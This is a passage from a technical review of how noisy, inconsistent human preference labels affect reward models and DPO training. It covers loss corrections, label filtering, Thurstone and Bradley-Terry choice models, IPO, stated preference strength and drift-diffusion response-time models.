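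The researchers tested the method on film reviews. They had a small language model continue the openings of IMDb reviews, then used a sentiment classifier in place of a human rater to label the more positive continuation in each pair as preferred. They dropped pairs with nearly equal scores and reversed each remaining label with probability 40%. With these noisy labels, standard DPO reached an average score of 0.88, while the corrected loss reached 0.99, the same as standard DPO with clean labels.

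These conditions are ideal for the flip model because every comparison had a clear right answer and the flips were independent. The gain on Anthropic's dialogues was smaller. With ε set to 0.1, the correction improved the win rate of Llama 2 7B by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for standard DPO.

### Correction compared with label smoothing

Label smoothing looks similar but has a plus sign where the correction has a minus:

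$$\bar\ell(y) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y) + \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{not } y)$$

With ε = 0.2, label smoothing counts each "A" label as 80% "A" and 20% "B". Mitchell proposed this for DPO in 2023 and called it conservative DPO. If the labels already contain flips, smoothing adds more. The table gives the score gap that a model would learn with each loss from unlimited labels with a flip rate of 0.2.

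| Loss | Gap when the true chance of A is 70% | Gap when the true chance of A is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, clean labels | 0.85 | 4.60 |
| Standard loss, flipped labels | 0.49 | 1.35 |
| Label smoothing, flipped labels | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Corrected loss, flipped labels | 0.85 | 4.60 |

Smoothing works better than the corrected loss when each pair has only one label. With ε = 0.2 and a single "A", the smoothed loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 80%, or a gap of 1.39, so it prevents the runaway certainty described earlier. The corrected loss makes that certainty worse. The standard loss on one label levels off at zero, but the corrected loss is −1.66 at a gap of 5 and keeps falling by about a third of a point for each further point of gap. Its guarantee applies to the average over many labels, so it may not hold for a model flexible enough to fit each label separately.

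Smoothing had mixed results on the film reviews. With DPO, it scored 0.83, below the uncorrected method's 0.88. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, it scored 0.87, above the standard loss (0.78) but below the corrected one (0.94).

### Letting the flip rate vary

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate flip rate for every pair of answers. A single rate would treat raters as equally likely to mislabel two short answers and two long essays. The paper's method, FA-DPO, estimates the rate with a logistic regression on the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the rewards implied by DPO. The regression uses the average of each measure over the two answers and the size of the difference between them, so the order of the answers does not affect the estimate.

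Xu and colleagues return to the direct approach and put the flip formula inside the logarithm. If $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded choice and $\varepsilon_x$ is the flip rate for that pair, the loss is

$$-\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

With the right flip rates and enough labels, this kind of loss is lowest at the true choice probability, which is what matters for training. This holds even though, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, its average value differs from that of the clean loss.

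The two approaches differ most when the model gives the recorded choice a low probability. If that probability is 1%, standard DPO adjusts the model towards the label with a weight of 0.99. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss raises the weight to 1.32, label smoothing lowers it to 0.79, and FA-DPO lowers it to 0.03, so FA-DPO nearly ignores such labels. If the estimated flip rate for a pair is 0.5, FA-DPO's weight is zero, and above 0.5 the model learns the opposite of the label.

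This works only if the model's own expectations are good, so training begins with a warm-up, which relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. After that, FA-DPO alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the language model. The mathematical guarantees are somewhat circular, because the proof for the language model assumes correct flip rates, while the proof for the flip rates assumes a language model that already predicts true preferences.

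Xu and colleagues compared FA-DPO with standard DPO, label smoothing, the corrected loss and two other methods. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and HH_Golden, a variant of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart. They added errors by reversing labels according to a random formula based on features of the answers. In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, counting ties as half.

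| Data and model | Labels reversed | Accuracy: FA-DPO / best rival | Win rate: FA-DPO / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Pythia 1B | none | 73.1% / 70.8% | 66.9% / 67.0% |
| UltraFeedback, Pythia 1B | 40% | 70.8% / 54.1% | 69.8% / 67.3% |
| HH_Golden, Pythia 1B | none | 99.6% / 99.2% | 88.7% / 88.4% |
| HH_Golden, Pythia 1B | 40% | 98.8% / 62.0% | 78.6% / 54.1% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 78.9% / 66.6% | 68.5% / 56.1% |

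FA-DPO's gains are large when Xu and colleagues add flipped labels to the data, but its gain in win rate is close to zero when they don't. The added flips also followed the kind of pattern that FA-DPO is designed to detect, although the researchers made the task harder by giving it only the length features. The results show that the method can correct this sort of error, but they give little evidence of how common the error is in real datasets.

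Xu and colleagues assume that most noise comes from outside the decision, such as from distraction or data tampering. The experiments on gambles and tilted patterns suggest otherwise, since most of the inconsistency in them arose while people were weighing the options. Long answers may well make raters less consistent, but a label isn't wrong just because the answers were hard to compare.

### Leaving suspicious labels unmatched

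*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SelectiveRM, a method for finding labels that clash with those of similar answers. It uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the best way to match one collection of things to another, such as bakeries to cafés at the lowest delivery cost. SelectiveRM matches the labels in a dataset to a reward model's predictions. It works on single answers marked good or bad rather than on pairs.

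A frozen language model first turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers $z$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cost of matching label $r_i$ to prediction $\hat r_j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

Ordinary training in effect matches every label to the model's prediction for the same answer. SelectiveRM can also match a label to the prediction for a different answer, and a match is better when the two answers are alike and the label fits the prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the labels and leaves out those with the worst matches. It will probably leave out a "bad" label if the model predicts "good" for that answer and all similar answers.

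Pan and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in three datasets and compared SelectiveRM with 15 other methods for handling noisy labels. On HelpSteer, an early dataset in NVIDIA's series, the mean squared error fell from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063 with SelectiveRM. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, it fell from 0.089 to 0.057. The best of the other methods reached 0.066 and 0.062 on these datasets, so existing methods already achieved most of the improvement. On UltraFeedback, the error fell less, from 0.120 to 0.107. Language models trained with the resulting reward model were also slightly safer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of safe answers on the HarmBench test rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

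The method relies on similar answers deserving similar labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors could make it fail. It could also fail when small differences matter, since a medical answer with one wrong digit in the dose will look almost identical to the correct version.

### Filtering by committee

A simpler approach is to compare raters' labels with the scores of other reward models. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, an earlier version of the paper that sorted the causes of disagreement in Anthropic's data. They took eight reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public test, and counted how many gave a higher score to the answer the rater chose in each pair. All eight did so for 37% of pairs, four to seven for another 37%, one to three for 19%, and none for 7%.

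To find out whether the models or the original raters were right, Yeh and colleagues had three people rejudge 40 pairs from each group. Where all eight models and at least two of the three people contradicted the label, 64% of the labels were plain mistakes like the board-game label. In most of the other cases, people could reasonably differ or both answers were poor. Even if 64% of all the labels that the eight models unanimously contradicted were plain mistakes, those mistakes would make up only about 4.6% of the dataset. The other labels surely include some mistakes too, but the models give much weaker evidence about which ones are wrong.

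Part of the problem is that raters and reward models had to pick a winner. The three new judges could also call both responses good or both bad, and they often chose "both bad" in the harmlessness part of the dataset. In one pair, both answers helped a user plan a burglary. It isn't useful to call a label on a pair like that a mistake just because it contradicts the whole committee.

If most of the contradicted labels were wrong, reversing them should work at least as well as removing them, because reversing a wrong label makes it correct. Yeh and Li (2025) tested this in *Clean First, Align Later*, which compares 13 cleaning methods. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on four datasets and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Some of the results are below, and higher scores are better.

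| Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of six models contradict | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only labels that all six contradict | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Keep 6,000 varied prompts, ignoring labels | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

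Removing the labels that most of the committee contradicted gave the highest score on all four datasets. Reversing them was worse than leaving them unchanged on three, which suggests that many of these labels were not simply the opposite of the right answer. The exception is Anthropic's data, which fits the plain mistakes that Yeh and colleagues found there.

The last two rows also fit poorly with the idea that cleaning works by removing errors. Labels that all six models contradict should be the most likely to be mistakes, yet removing only those lowered the score on three datasets. Choosing varied prompts without looking at the labels raised the score on three. A better model after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the discarded labels were wrong. The scoring could also be circular, because a reward model may give higher scores to language models trained on labels that match other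 reward models' predictions.

### Where published noise rates come from

Pan and colleagues estimate that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy. They used Cleanlab, a software library that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 examples. The rate was 48% for SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit comments, but 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer and 6.1% for UltraFeedback.

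The high flip rates for SHP and Anthropic's data may come from how Pan and colleagues prepared them. A true rate of 48% would make SHP's labels little better than random. The three datasets with low rates grade each answer individually, while SHP and Anthropic's data record which of two answers people preferred. Pan and colleagues' method is applied to one answer at a time. Anthropic's training set has about 161,000 pairs, so the 321,600 examples are probably the individual answers, marked "chosen" or "rejected". Those labels depend on the other answer in the pair, so a good answer can correctly be marked "rejected" and a poor one "chosen".

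This alone can produce a high apparent noise rate. Suppose answers vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and raters always pick the better of two random answers, so no label is wrong. An answer of quality $q$ wins with probability $q$. The best predictor that sees only one answer will therefore guess "chosen" whenever $q$ is above 0.5, and it will contradict a quarter of the labels. If the two answers in each pair are usually close in quality, that share approaches a half. Cleanlab's rule is stricter than simple contradiction, so this example doesn't predict exactly what it would flag, but it does show that the 39% can't be read as the share of raters' choices that were mistakes.

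Other ways of counting give very different figures for the same dataset. Fewer than half of Yeh and colleagues' reward models agreed with 26% of the labels, and none agreed with 7%. An agreement rate can also be converted into a flip rate by assuming that every pair has a right answer. If Anthropic's researchers and raters made independent mistakes at the same rate, their 63% agreement would imply

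$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 0.63$$

which gives a flip rate of just under 25%. This calculation counts every difference of opinion as somebody's error.

Overestimating the flip rate $\varepsilon$ harms training. If a fraction $q$ of labels favour A, the corrected loss has a target probability of $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.39 would turn 70% agreement into a target of 141%. No probability can reach that, so training would keep pushing the two scores apart, as it would for every pair on which more than 61% of labels agree.

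### Close calls and minority views

The main objection to correcting labels is that it also removes genuine variation. Suppose people pick A over B 70% of the time because the two answers are close. A reference model that always identifies the more popular answer will contradict every "B" label, although none of them is a mistake. Removing or reversing those labels leaves 100% for A, so even a perfect reference model would make the preference for A look certain when it isn't.

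Supporters of loss correction can reply that it deletes nothing. With the right flip rate ε, the corrected loss recovers the 70%, and it leaves an even split at 50% whatever the value of ε. This is a good answer for close calls if ε is estimated from real mistakes, but it does not help with minority views. If a fifth of raters consistently want something different, a correction with ε = 0.2 turns the other raters' 80% majority into 100%.

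Supporters of filtering also have a different reply, that close calls have little value. Xu and colleagues see it as an advantage that FA-DPO ignores pairs with a flip rate of 0.5, because they think such pairs can make the model worse. Yeh and Li's finding that removing doubtful labels worked best gives this view some support. Filtering may be good enough for choosing the better of two answers, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score gap, which is harder to learn without close calls.

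Some researchers keep ambiguity separate from error. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) sorted Anthropic's data into categories, including "vague" for pairs that even human judges find hard to tell apart. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues object that DPO usually treats a pair that divides raters the same as one they all agree on. They propose using the reliability of the labels to guide training. But measuring disagreement requires several labels per pair, and most preference datasets don't have them.

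## The view that inconsistency shows how strong a preference is

Psychologists collected repeated judgements of the same pair long before anyone trained a reward model, because they could learn from the inconsistency. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) describes a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample or a child's drawing. Someone compares two samples many times. If they pick the first one 55% of the time, they see the samples as close in quality, and if they pick it 95% of the time, they see them as far apart. On this view, engineers who remove contradictory labels lose some of the information about how strong a preference is.

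Balance scales work in much the same way. Steady scales show only which of two parcels is heavier. If a draught keeps rocking them, the heavier parcel still goes down more often, and the greater the difference in weight, the more often it does.

Suppose someone always picks tea over coffee and coffee over water. Their choices show the order of the three drinks, but not whether tea is slightly better than coffee or vastly better. If their choices are noisy instead, and they pick tea over coffee 60% of the time and coffee over water 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives gaps of 0.41 and 2.94, so coffee is much closer to tea than to water.

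### From random utility to the logistic formula

Thurstone's theory was an early random utility model, in which each look at a sample leaves an impression somewhat better or worse than usual. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the usual values of two options, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the spreads (standard deviations) of their random terms, and $r$ the correlation between those terms. If the random terms follow a normal curve, then

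$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2-2r\,s_A s_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$.

The full formula is hard to use because, as Thurstone pointed out, there are always more unknowns than observations if every pair can have its own correlation. The simplest of Thurstone's five versions, Case V, sets the correlation to zero and gives every option the same spread. If that spread is the unit of measurement, two options are one unit apart when one is chosen over the other 76% of the time.

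The Bradley-Terry formula comes from the Gumbel distribution instead, as mentioned earlier, and the proof is short. A standard Gumbel term falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Let $\Delta = u_A - u_B$. A person picks A when B's random term is less than A's random term plus $\Delta$. If A's term happens to equal $x$, the probability of this is $\exp(-e^{-(x+\Delta)})$. Averaging over all values of $x$, weighted by how likely each one is, gives

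$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x+\Delta)}\big)\; e^{-x}\exp\!\big(-e^{-x}\big)\,dx$$

Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns this into an easy integral:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta)$$

The two curves are similar except where choices are nearly certain. The unit for gaps in the table is the standard deviation of the difference between the two random terms.

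| How often people pick A | Gap with normal terms | Gap with Gumbel terms |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 3.81 |

In 1959, the psychologist Luce derived the logistic formula without any random terms. As Rodríguez explains, Luce assumed only that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available.

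*Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, by the economist McFadden (1972; published as a book chapter in 1974), applied the same mathematics to choices among several options, such as driving or taking the bus. In an early test, McFadden's team surveyed travellers before the BART rail system opened around San Francisco and forecast that it would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later admitted in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus.

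McFadden was mostly describing differences in taste between people, while Thurstone began with one person whose answers vary.

### Only the product of β and the scores matters

Choices reveal only the product of β and the score gap, so strong preferences with a lot of noise look the same as weak preferences with little noise. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though the data cannot reveal it, and that this matters when applying the model in a particular context.

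Suppose careful raters with β = 2 label answers to legal questions, and hurried raters with β = 0.5 label jokes. In every pair, the better option is worth one unit more than the other. The careful raters pick it 88% of the time and the hurried raters 62%. A reward model with β fixed at 1 infers a gap of 2 units between the legal answers and 0.5 between the jokes, even though the true gaps are equal.

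### Three assumptions and how they fail

Choice rates measure the distance between two options on a single scale only if the random terms are independent, the noise is the same for every pair, and other options don't affect the choice.

Thurstone described two ways the random terms can be correlated. A judge in a generous mood sees both handwriting samples as better than usual, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast makes it negative, because a sample that seems unusually good makes the other look worse. If two options have a true gap of 1, each with a spread of 1, and the terms are independent, people choose the better one 76% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the errors partly cancel and the rate rises to 84%, from which Case V would infer a gap of 1.41. With a correlation of −0.5, the rate falls to 72% and the inferred gap to 0.82. If the correlation were the same for all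 pairs, it would only change the scale. But raters' errors are probably more correlated when one answer is a corrected copy of the other, as in the earlier example, so Case V would exaggerate those gaps relative to the rest.

Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* also gives an example of unequal noise, with three specimens, A, B and C. B's spread is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. B is better than A by the size of A's spread, and C is better than B by the size of B's. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the second distance is 1.5 times the first. A model that assumes equal noise would estimate the two distances as equal. Such a model will also tend to underestimate the gap between two answers that are hard to judge. *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* accepts equal noise for many simple stimuli, but rejects it for stimuli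 that differ in ambiguity, as written answers surely do.

Luce's condition on other options is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stata's *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* illustrates it with people who are twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a new bus attracts 25% of them, the condition implies that 50% will drive and 25% will walk, which keeps the ratio at two to one.

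In the best-known counterexample, commuters split evenly between a car and a red bus, and then the bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus. Luce's condition implies that each option will get a third of the commuters, but half would actually keep driving and the rest would split between the buses. A researcher who fitted the model to the new choices would find the car ahead of the red bus by ln(0.50/0.25), or 0.69, although commuters offered only those two would still split evenly. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the condition "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model with correlated random terms instead.

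The bus problem mainly concerns developers who fit scores to a rater's favourite among several answers, because raters who compare two answers at a time never face a third option. But Luce's condition also applies to pairwise comparisons. It requires the odds of choosing A over C to equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C.

### When a preference looks certain

Near-certain choices are poor evidence of how large a preference gap is. Thurstone noted that choice rates of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable and worked out how to weight them. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard error of the estimated gap after $n$ independent labels is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the choice rate. With 100 labels, this is 0.2 at a choice rate of 55% and 1.0 at 99%.

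Xu and Kankanhalli show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) how such errors spread to pairs that nobody has labelled. Suppose people pick A over B 99% of the time and B over C only 2% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives A a 67% chance against C. But if a model learns 99.99% for the first pair, it predicts 99.5% for A against C, and if it learns 98.01%, it predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% where its formula gives 99.5%.) Two models could therefore differ by less than two percentage points on the labelled pair and by almost 50 on the unlabelled one.

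Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same instability arises with any smooth curve that links score gaps to probabilities, including Thurstone's. Developers can either accept it or deliberately weaken strong preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that accepting it may make sense for a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow area. Longer rankings were less sensitive in their analysis, but cost more to collect.

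Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the preference for one pair at 99%, varied another, and left the third pair out of the data. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the trained model's preferences from near 0% to near 100%. Some jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, so the experiment is better evidence that small changes can have large effects than that the theory explains why.

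Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a related problem in how DPO treats strong preferences. They describe preference training as a search for the language model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(p)\big] - \tau \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that people prefer the model's answer to an alternative, the KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. The function $\Psi$ sets how much a given choice probability is worth. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to $\Psi(p) = \ln(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds.

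Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising $p$ from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. When a comparison has only one label, the observed rate is always 100%. The log-odds are then infinite, so no finite penalty can limit how far the model shifts toward the preferred answer.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets $\Psi(p) = p$, which can never exceed 1. For each label, IPO minimises

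$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2, \qquad h = \ln\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi(\text{rejected})} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}$$

DPO keeps pushing $h$ up after a single label, but IPO has a finite target and pulls $h$ back if it overshoots. The table shows the result for a model that can give only two answers, A and B, and starts with a 50% chance of each.

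| How often people pick A | DPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 52% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

In exchange, IPO loses much of the information about how strong a preference is. When the choice rate rises from 90% to 99%, the Bradley-Terry gap more than doubles, but IPO's target rises by less than a quarter. An answer's value under IPO is also its average win rate, which depends on the answers it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how the choice of those answers affects the trained model.

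Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with up to four possible answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training a language model on Anthropic's data with either DPO or IPO made it significantly worse at common-sense reasoning and mathematics. IPO limits how far the model moves on the labelled pairs, but this does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities.

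### Consistency and importance

People can be very consistent about something that hardly matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one of them. In the other pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Raters would pick the better answer almost every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would put a similar gap between the two answers' scores in each pair.

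This matters because training involves trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the total loss fell. They also prove that no method can always find the best language model from binary choices alone. Two developers could agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree on which prompts matter most. Their labels would be identical, so any method would give both the same model, which would be the wrong one for at least one of them.

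A defender of choice frequencies could fairly object that the proof treats each label as a fixed fact and so leaves out the information in repeated choices. But this objection doesn't affect the spelling example. Noise measures how easily people can tell which answer is better, and this matches importance only if people find important differences easier to judge correctly than trivial ones.

### Ten labels on one pair or one label on ten pairs

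The most direct way to get a choice rate is to label the same pair many times. Someone who sees the pair again may remember their earlier answer, so developers usually ask several people instead. The rate then also reflects differences between those people. Developers can train on the share who picked A, called a soft label or soft target, by using it in place of $y$ in the cross-entropy loss. A target of 0.7 gives the same average loss as seven "A" labels and three "B" labels entered separately.

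Ten labels still give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 would take 84 labels. If all ten labels are "A", the target is 100% and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Adding one imaginary label for each answer lowers the target to 11/12, or 92%, and the gap to 2.4.

Ten labels on one pair take about as much reading time as one label on each of ten pairs. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer answers with examples to answers without them. In half of the pairs, people choose the answer with examples 90% of the time, and in the other half they choose it 50% of the time, so the average is 70%.

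| Plan | Typical error in estimating the 70% average | Can it reveal the mix of 90% and 50% pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels on one pair | 24 points | Not from one pair, but it can if repeated on many |
| One label on each of ten pairs | 14 points | Only if something in the text separates the two kinds |

Spreading the labels across many pairs is better for learning general patterns because a single pair may be unusual. But if the developer can't see what separates the two kinds of pair, single labels look the same as if every pair had a rate of 70%. A sensible compromise is to label most pairs once and a random sample of them several times, to check whether the reward model's probabilities are right.

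### Asking raters how strong a preference is

Raters can also report how strong their preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that has no tie, which forces people to pick a side. But "much better" may mean different things to different raters, and the top of a five-point scale is not five times as good as the bottom.

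Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, since $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements and adjusted for how widely each rater's amounts varied. Raters reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice, which is far less extra time than labelling each pair ten times would take. In one high-value pair, the rejected answer was only a spreadsheet error, "#NAME?". In a low-value pair, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative. Raters didn't actually pay, though, and people may say they would pay more than they really would.

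They then trained language models to match the stated amounts with a variant of DPO. In a test with pairs of very simple models that differed on only three prompts, the new method favoured the model that raters preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. With a full-sized language model, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the results were weighted by the stated amounts, the new method led by 56.7% to 52.8%, but it did worse on differences of style. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4's answers, rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. These gains are small, but they appear where one would expect if the amounts measure importance.

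Raters' confidence is another possible measure. In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether weighting labels by raters' stated confidence would improve alignment. Developers could give less weight to choices that a rater was unsure about, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. AISI notes that confidence weighting generally makes combined estimates more precise, but lists its effect on alignment as an open problem.

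The answer may depend on how developers use people's stated confidence. Multiplying a label's loss by 0.2 reduces its influence, but the loss still keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. Turning "70% sure" into a soft target of 0.7 makes the loss lowest at a gap of 0.85. That works only if people who say they are 70% sure would make the same choice about 70% of the time. This is doubtful if, as Herce Castañón and colleagues argue, people fail to allow for some of their own noise.

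Confidence is also different from importance. A rater can be certain that one answer is better even when the two differ only by a comma. AISI's question assumes that each answer has a quality someone could in principle establish, so confidence means the chance of being right. On matters of taste, it is less clear what the rater is confident about. *ResponseRank* infers the strength of a preference from signals such as how long the rater took to choose, without asking any extra questions.

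## The view that the decision process should be modelled, with response times

Someone who picks an answer at once probably has a stronger preference than someone who hesitates for a minute, but both choices are recorded with the same label. Some researchers therefore propose recording how long each choice takes and interpreting the time with a model of how people decide. Software can log times automatically, so raters would have no extra work.

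Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop that recommends products one at a time. Customers skip almost everything, so their choices barely distinguish products they mildly dislike from products they would never consider, though they probably skip the latter faster.

### How the drift-diffusion model works

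The drift-diffusion model (DDM) treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero, and positive values favour answer A while negative values favour answer B. It changes from moment to moment for two reasons. A steady drift $v$, equal to the difference in utility between A and B, pushes it towards the better answer, and random noise knocks it up and down. After time $t$, the total is

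$$W_t = v\,t + B_t$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion, a random path whose average is zero and whose variance after time $t$ is $t$. The rater chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary $b$ and B if it reaches $-b$ first.

The distance to the boundary represents the rater's caution. A more cautious rater waits for more evidence, and so takes longer but chooses more consistently. The noise acts during the decision, so a rater whose utilities never change can still reach different boundaries on different days. This fits the experiments on gambles and tilted patterns described earlier.

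The choice probability follows from a standard fact about Brownian motion, which is that the average of $e^{-2vW_t}$ stays at 1 throughout the decision. It therefore also equals 1 at the moment of choice, when $W_t$ is either $b$ or $-b$. If $p$ is the probability of choosing A, then

$$p\,e^{-2bv} + (1-p)\,e^{2bv} = 1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \sigma(2bv)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to $2b$, so more cautious raters have a higher β.

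The mean time is just as easy to find. The noise averages out to zero, so the average final total is $v$ times the mean time. Code each choice as +1 for A and −1 for B. The average final total is then also $b$ times the mean choice, and therefore

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}} = \frac{v}{b}$$

The mean choice is $p-(1-p)$, which equals $\tanh(bv)$, so the mean time is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$. For two equally good answers, it is $b^2$.

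The table gives some values for $b = 1$.

| Drift $v$ | Chance of choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.25 | 4 |

Response times are most useful when choices are nearly unanimous. Between $v = 2$ and $v = 4$, the chance of choosing A rises by less than two percentage points, but the mean time falls by almost half because a stronger drift carries the evidence to the boundary sooner. Suppose a rater judges the same pair 20 times. At $v = 2$, there is about a 70% chance that all 20 choices would be A, and the choices alone would then look the same as those at $v = 4$. The average times would usually distinguish the two cases, at about 0.48 and 0.25, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.03.

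Response times also help separate β from the score gap, since choices alone determine only their product. A 73% choice rate means that $bv$ is 0.5. If the ratio in the last column is also 0.5, multiplying the two gives $v^2 = 0.25$, so $v$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1. But this works only because the model fixes the amount of noise per unit of time, and people may differ in that noise too.

### What times reveal without a particular kind of noise

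The DDM makes detailed assumptions about noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) ask what we can learn about preferences from response times without those assumptions. They start from a random utility model and assume that people decide faster when the difference in utility between the options at that moment is larger.

Choices alone can be misleading in such a model. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B on 60% of occasions, and B is worth 2 more than A on the other 40%. The person usually chooses A, but B is worth 0.2 more on average. The usual models rule this out by assuming the noise is symmetric.

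Let $U$ be the momentary gap in favour of A. Its average can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(U > s) - P(U < -s)\big]\,ds$$

Since larger gaps lead to faster choices, $P(U > s)$ is how often the person chooses A within a certain time limit, and $P(U < -s)$ is how often they choose B within the same limit. If they choose A more often than B within every time limit, the integral is positive, and A must be worth more on average whatever the distribution of the noise. In the example, the B choices are the fast ones, so the person chooses B more often within short limits, and the data are not enough to tell which option is worth more.

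This conclusion is weaker but safer than the DDM's, because it gives only the direction of a preference, not its size. With symmetric noise, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues could infer more, and response times also helped predict choices outside the data. But comparing two options at every time limit requires many timed choices between them, which typical preference datasets don't have.

### Learning utilities from choices and times

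Li, Zhang and colleagues make better use of limited data by combining data from different pairs of options. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that its utility is a weighted sum of those features. The ratio of mean choice to mean response time is then also a weighted sum, so ordinary linear regression can estimate the weights up to a common scale. With choices alone, the usual method is logistic regression.

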